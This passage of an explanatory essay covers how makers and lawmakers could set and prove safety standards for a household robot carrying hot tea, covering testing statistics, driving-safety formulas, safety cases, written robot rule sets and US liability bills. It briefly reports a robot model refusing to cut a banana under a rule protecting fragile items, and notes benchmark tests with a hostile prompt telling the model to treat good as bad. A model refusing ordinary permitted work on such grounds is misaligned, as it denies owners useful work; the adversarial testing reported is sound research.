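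The earlier figures for holding still ($100, 80 per cent, five years and $500,000) give a break-even rate of one scald per 20,000 robot-years. An engineer could treat that rate as a specification and require the precaution on any robot that exceeds it.

But the threshold changes with each estimate. If a scald causes a loss of $1 million, the threshold becomes one per 40,000 robot-years. If the loss stays at the original estimate but the pauses annoy owners enough that the precaution effectively costs $400, it becomes one per 5,000. The value of a chore is hardest to estimate when no robot has done it before, because nobody has yet paid for it. A maker could at least measure how often the robot pauses and ask owners what discount they would accept for a robot that pauses that often.

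### The rule of three

Even with a clear threshold, the maker has to show that its robot meets it. Suppose that scalds happen independently at a steady rate *r*. The probability of seeing none in *N* robot-years is *e*⁻ʳᴺ. To rule out a rate of *r* or higher with 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be at most 5 per cent:

*e*⁻ʳᴺ ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*.

By the rule of three, the maker needs about 30,000 robot-years without a scald to show that the scald rate is below 1 in 10,000 robot-years. A thousand robots would take 30 years to accumulate that much operation, and 100,000 robots would take less than four months.

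A safe robot can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 50,000, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one scald in 30,000 robot-years. After a single scald, the maker would need about 47,000 robot-years in total to support the same claim. Updates add to the problem because a new policy may behave differently, so evidence from the old one may not apply. If a fleet of 100,000 robots gets a new policy every month, each version accumulates only about 8,300 robot-years, which can rule out rates above roughly 1 in 2,800.

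Staged tests are much faster because engineers can create the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a toddler approaches the average robot five times a year while it is carrying something hot, and that one spill in ten causes a serious scald. A scald rate of 1 in 10,000 robot-years then corresponds to one spill per 5,000 approaches. By the rule of three, 15,000 staged approaches without a spill would be enough. Ten robots doing 100 approaches a day each would finish in 15 days. But the result depends on the two assumed figures and on whether the dummies move like toddlers.

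Simulation is faster still, but may be a poor guide to the rate of dangerous events. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three trained policies in simulation and on a physical robot arm, under twelve matched conditions with 30 runs of each. Task success rates agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), but safety violation rates showed almost no relationship (0.09). The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person rather than software judged the physical runs, so better simulations might predict violations more accurately. For now, a maker could use simulation to find dangerous behaviour, but should not rely on it to show that such behaviour is rare.

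### Safe distances and careful drivers

Makers of automated cars faced these problems earlier. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance a car must keep from the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*.

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed and *ρ* the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds, then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *c*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

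If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 56.5 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to about 36 metres. The formula is exact, but someone has to choose the values. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the assumptions such models should make about other road users but does not set the values.

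Traffic rules can also contain terms that require human judgment. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated the British Highway Code's rules on junctions into a form of English that a computer can process as logic. Simulated cars consulted the rules before entering a junction, and monitoring software recorded violations. Stopping behind the line at a stop sign is easy to encode, but the same rule requires drivers to wait for a "safe gap in the traffic", and a program needs a further rule to decide what counts as safe. Sartor and colleagues also assumed that the cars' sensors were always right.

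Some argue that an automated car should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That phrase is almost as vague as "reasonable care", but regulators can make it precise. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model of a competent and careful driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Testers can calculate whether that driver would have avoided a collision and compare the result with what the automated car did.

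A standards body could similarly film careful adults carrying kettles past child-sized dummies, then measure how far from the dummies they stay and how quickly they react. The robot would have to do at least as well. But a human benchmark would be too lenient wherever a robot could easily do better, for instance by always using a lid.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often use a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the tea robot, the main claim might be that it can safely carry hot liquids in homes with toddlers. Supporting claims would be that it notices an approaching child and that it can then stop without spilling. If noticing and stopping each succeed in 99 per cent of approaches and their failures are independent, both succeed in about 98 per cent. Setting out the argument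 this way shows which claim most needs better evidence.

Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, report on a 2024 workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what such a case should contain. The robots in question inspect railways, nuclear sites, piers and fires, but much of the list would suit a home robot:

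- an explicit statement of the assumptions about the robot and its surroundings
- evidence about fallback modes as well as normal operation
- measures against foreseeable misuse by operators and misbehaviour by the robot
- tests showing that the safety system works independently of the AI
- both simulated and physical trials, starting in restricted environments
- a comparison of several possible designs

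The comparison of designs is much like the American search for a reasonable alternative. The British bodies expect it to follow the principle of reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than the Hand formula. In the earlier example, making the tea robot hold still at two metres instead of one removed another $20 of harm for $30. The American test would not require that change, but the British principle probably would, because $30 is not grossly disproportionate to $20.

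A safety case does not determine how much risk is acceptable, and a maker can build a persuasive one on a weak assumption. In Britain's nuclear industry, a regulator examines the safety case before a plant operates. But a home robot's maker might be the only one to read its safety case until an injured child's lawyers obtain it.

### Written rules for robot models

Another approach is to give robots that understand language their safety rules in ordinary words. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution. They had AI models write rules from altered photographs of homes and offices, then revise each rule by imagining cases where it would go wrong.

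The ASIMOV benchmark tests how well a model applies a constitution, meaning a set of written rules, to questions drawn partly from American hospitals' injury reports. In each question, the model reads a situation, sometimes with an image, and judges whether an instruction would violate the constitution. Its answer is compared with people's judgment of whether the instruction is undesirable. With the best of the 339 constitutions tested, the model agreed with people 87.7 per cent of the time under normal conditions and 80.9 per cent when a hostile prompt told it to treat good as bad, for a reported average of 84.3 per cent. The constitution helped far more against the hostile prompt than under normal conditions, where the model scored 83.6 per cent without one.

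The best constitution had almost 300,000 characters, which made it too long for most people to check and slow for a robot to process. Rules also have odd consequences. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are not meant for uses that need safety guarantees.

The injury reports may be more useful to a robot maker than the scores. They come from a public database of emergency-room visits, so a company could hardly argue that a hazard that appears there many times was unforeseeable. A published constitution carries some legal risk, though, because every breach could count as a malfunction under the legal interpretation behind Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

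Newer models have improved on the specific abilities the tea robot needs. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version of Google's ASIMOV tests, which added rules about a robot's physical limits. *ARC* (2026) reports that no model tested on that version reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and that models understood danger better from text than from video. 4o4 AI reports that a later Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was substantially better at obeying constraints such as "don't handle liquids". In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announced further significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

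These tests mainly concern whether a model reasons correctly, and a robot can know a rule and still spill the tea. Peng and colleagues therefore checked movements. They wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. In 30 of the tasks, the robot had to put a lid on a container before moving it. For the kettle, the rule would be

(not carried) **W** (lid on),

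where **W** means "until, if ever". The kettle must stay where it is until the lid is on, and if the lid never goes on, the robot must never carry it. Software checks the rule at every step of a run, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the robot broke it.

The policies trained for these tasks broke a safety rule in 6 to 21 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task. Before the extra training, three policies broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs the robot never touched the objects. A maker should therefore measure how often the robot completes the task safely. This measure is also closer to the risk-utility test, which takes usefulness into account.

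Peng and colleagues also trained policies with and without the safety rule in their instructions. For the policy π0.5, stating the task's safety rule in plain English raised the share of safe runs from 61 to 74 per cent when the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, but lowered the share from 70 to 62 per cent when it had to stack objects. These figures count only runs in which the robot touched the objects. A maker therefore cannot assume that a policy will follow a safety rule just because the rule is in its instructions.

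Separate software can enforce some rules without relying on the policy. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks that run at the robot's controller and can intervene during a task. A similar check could stop a robot from lifting an open kettle. It would have to determine from camera images whether the kettle is open, whereas Peng and colleagues' software could read the exact state of the simulation.

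### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Legislators could settle some of these questions by listing what courts should consider. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states. It would classify "frontier" AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The injured person would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law.

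It is debatable whether the bill covers robot policies. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, describes the covered models as trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, which would probably exclude most robot policies. In the bill itself, meeting that figure is one of two ways to qualify as a developer. The other is to develop, maintain or control a frontier model, which the bill defines without a computing threshold. A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and to cause death or serious injury if it operated without meaningful human control. A policy that understands spoken orders, plans chores and carries boiling water seems to qualify. The bill excludes models confined to a single, well-defined task, such as a policy for a machine that only folds laundry at a fixed table.

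The definition of a "deployer" is also very broad. It includes anyone who uses a frontier model for their own purposes, so a parent who asks the robot for tea might be one. If the model were defective and the parent's actions helped cause the burn, the parent might share liability with the maker. The drafters were probably thinking of businesses, and legislators could easily exclude ordinary owners.

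The bill lists three groups of factors for deciding whether a model is defective: control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and testing before release. Engineers could turn several of them into requirements:

- Developers should test again after fine-tuning a model or materially improving its abilities.
- They should test human controls under realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory.
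- They must keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, or a court may assume that missing records would have counted against them.

The factor on human control fits a home robot less well. A court would consider whether a person could have intervened in time to prevent the harm. Water falling one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second, so no parent could press a stop button in time after the kettle tips. Useful control has to be automatic or come earlier, for instance by having the robot ask an adult before it picks up the kettle. For models that operate autonomously, the bill refers to "bounded domains" with specified limits, which suits a home robot no better than the Machinery Regulation's similar condition.

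The remaining terms are mostly familiar, such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "adequate". A developer could check whether it had tested the model, but not whether its testing was "reasonable in scope". Following a voluntary standard would not by itself protect the developer. The institute's companion proposal for strict liability would remove the need to prove a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, which presumably would not include the scalding of one child.

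### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill that would let people sue the developers of AI systems in federal court and let states provide stronger protection. It covers robots more clearly than the model bill does, because its definition of an AI system includes systems built into hardware and has no size threshold. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg also reads the bill as covering AI components in larger systems.

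The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear. This would largely answer Ramakrishnan's worry that a model's weights are discovered rather than designed. A child's lawyers could present poor testing as a design fault, and the maker could not argue that an emergent movement was not part of the design.

Under the bill, as under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, plaintiffs would ordinarily have to prove a reasonable alternative design. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design but does not define the term, as the law firm Leake Andersson points out in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill also allows strict liability for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". It attaches the alternative-design requirement to the claim for careless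 design, so it is unclear whether a plaintiff could avoid that requirement by relying on strict liability.

If a developer does not specify an intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and how it distributes the product. For a robot sold to families, the intended use would probably include making tea. An owner would face less risk of liability than under the model bill, because people who only use an AI system are liable mainly if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse it.

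The most precise standard under the bill would be one the developer wrote itself. A developer would be liable if it made a factual statement or promise about its product, the product did not match it, and someone was hurt as a result. For example, if a developer advertised that its robot keeps hot liquids at least one metre from children, a child scalded by liquid the robot was holding half a metre away would have a clear claim.

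Congress has not acted on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. Another proposal, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the act covered robots, it could help visitors' children sue.

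The AI LEAD Act also adopts the Third Restatement's rule on violations of safety regulations. No American regulator has set a minimum distance between children and open containers of hot liquid carried by home robots, but if one required a metre, the bill would make that distance enforceable in a child's lawsuit.
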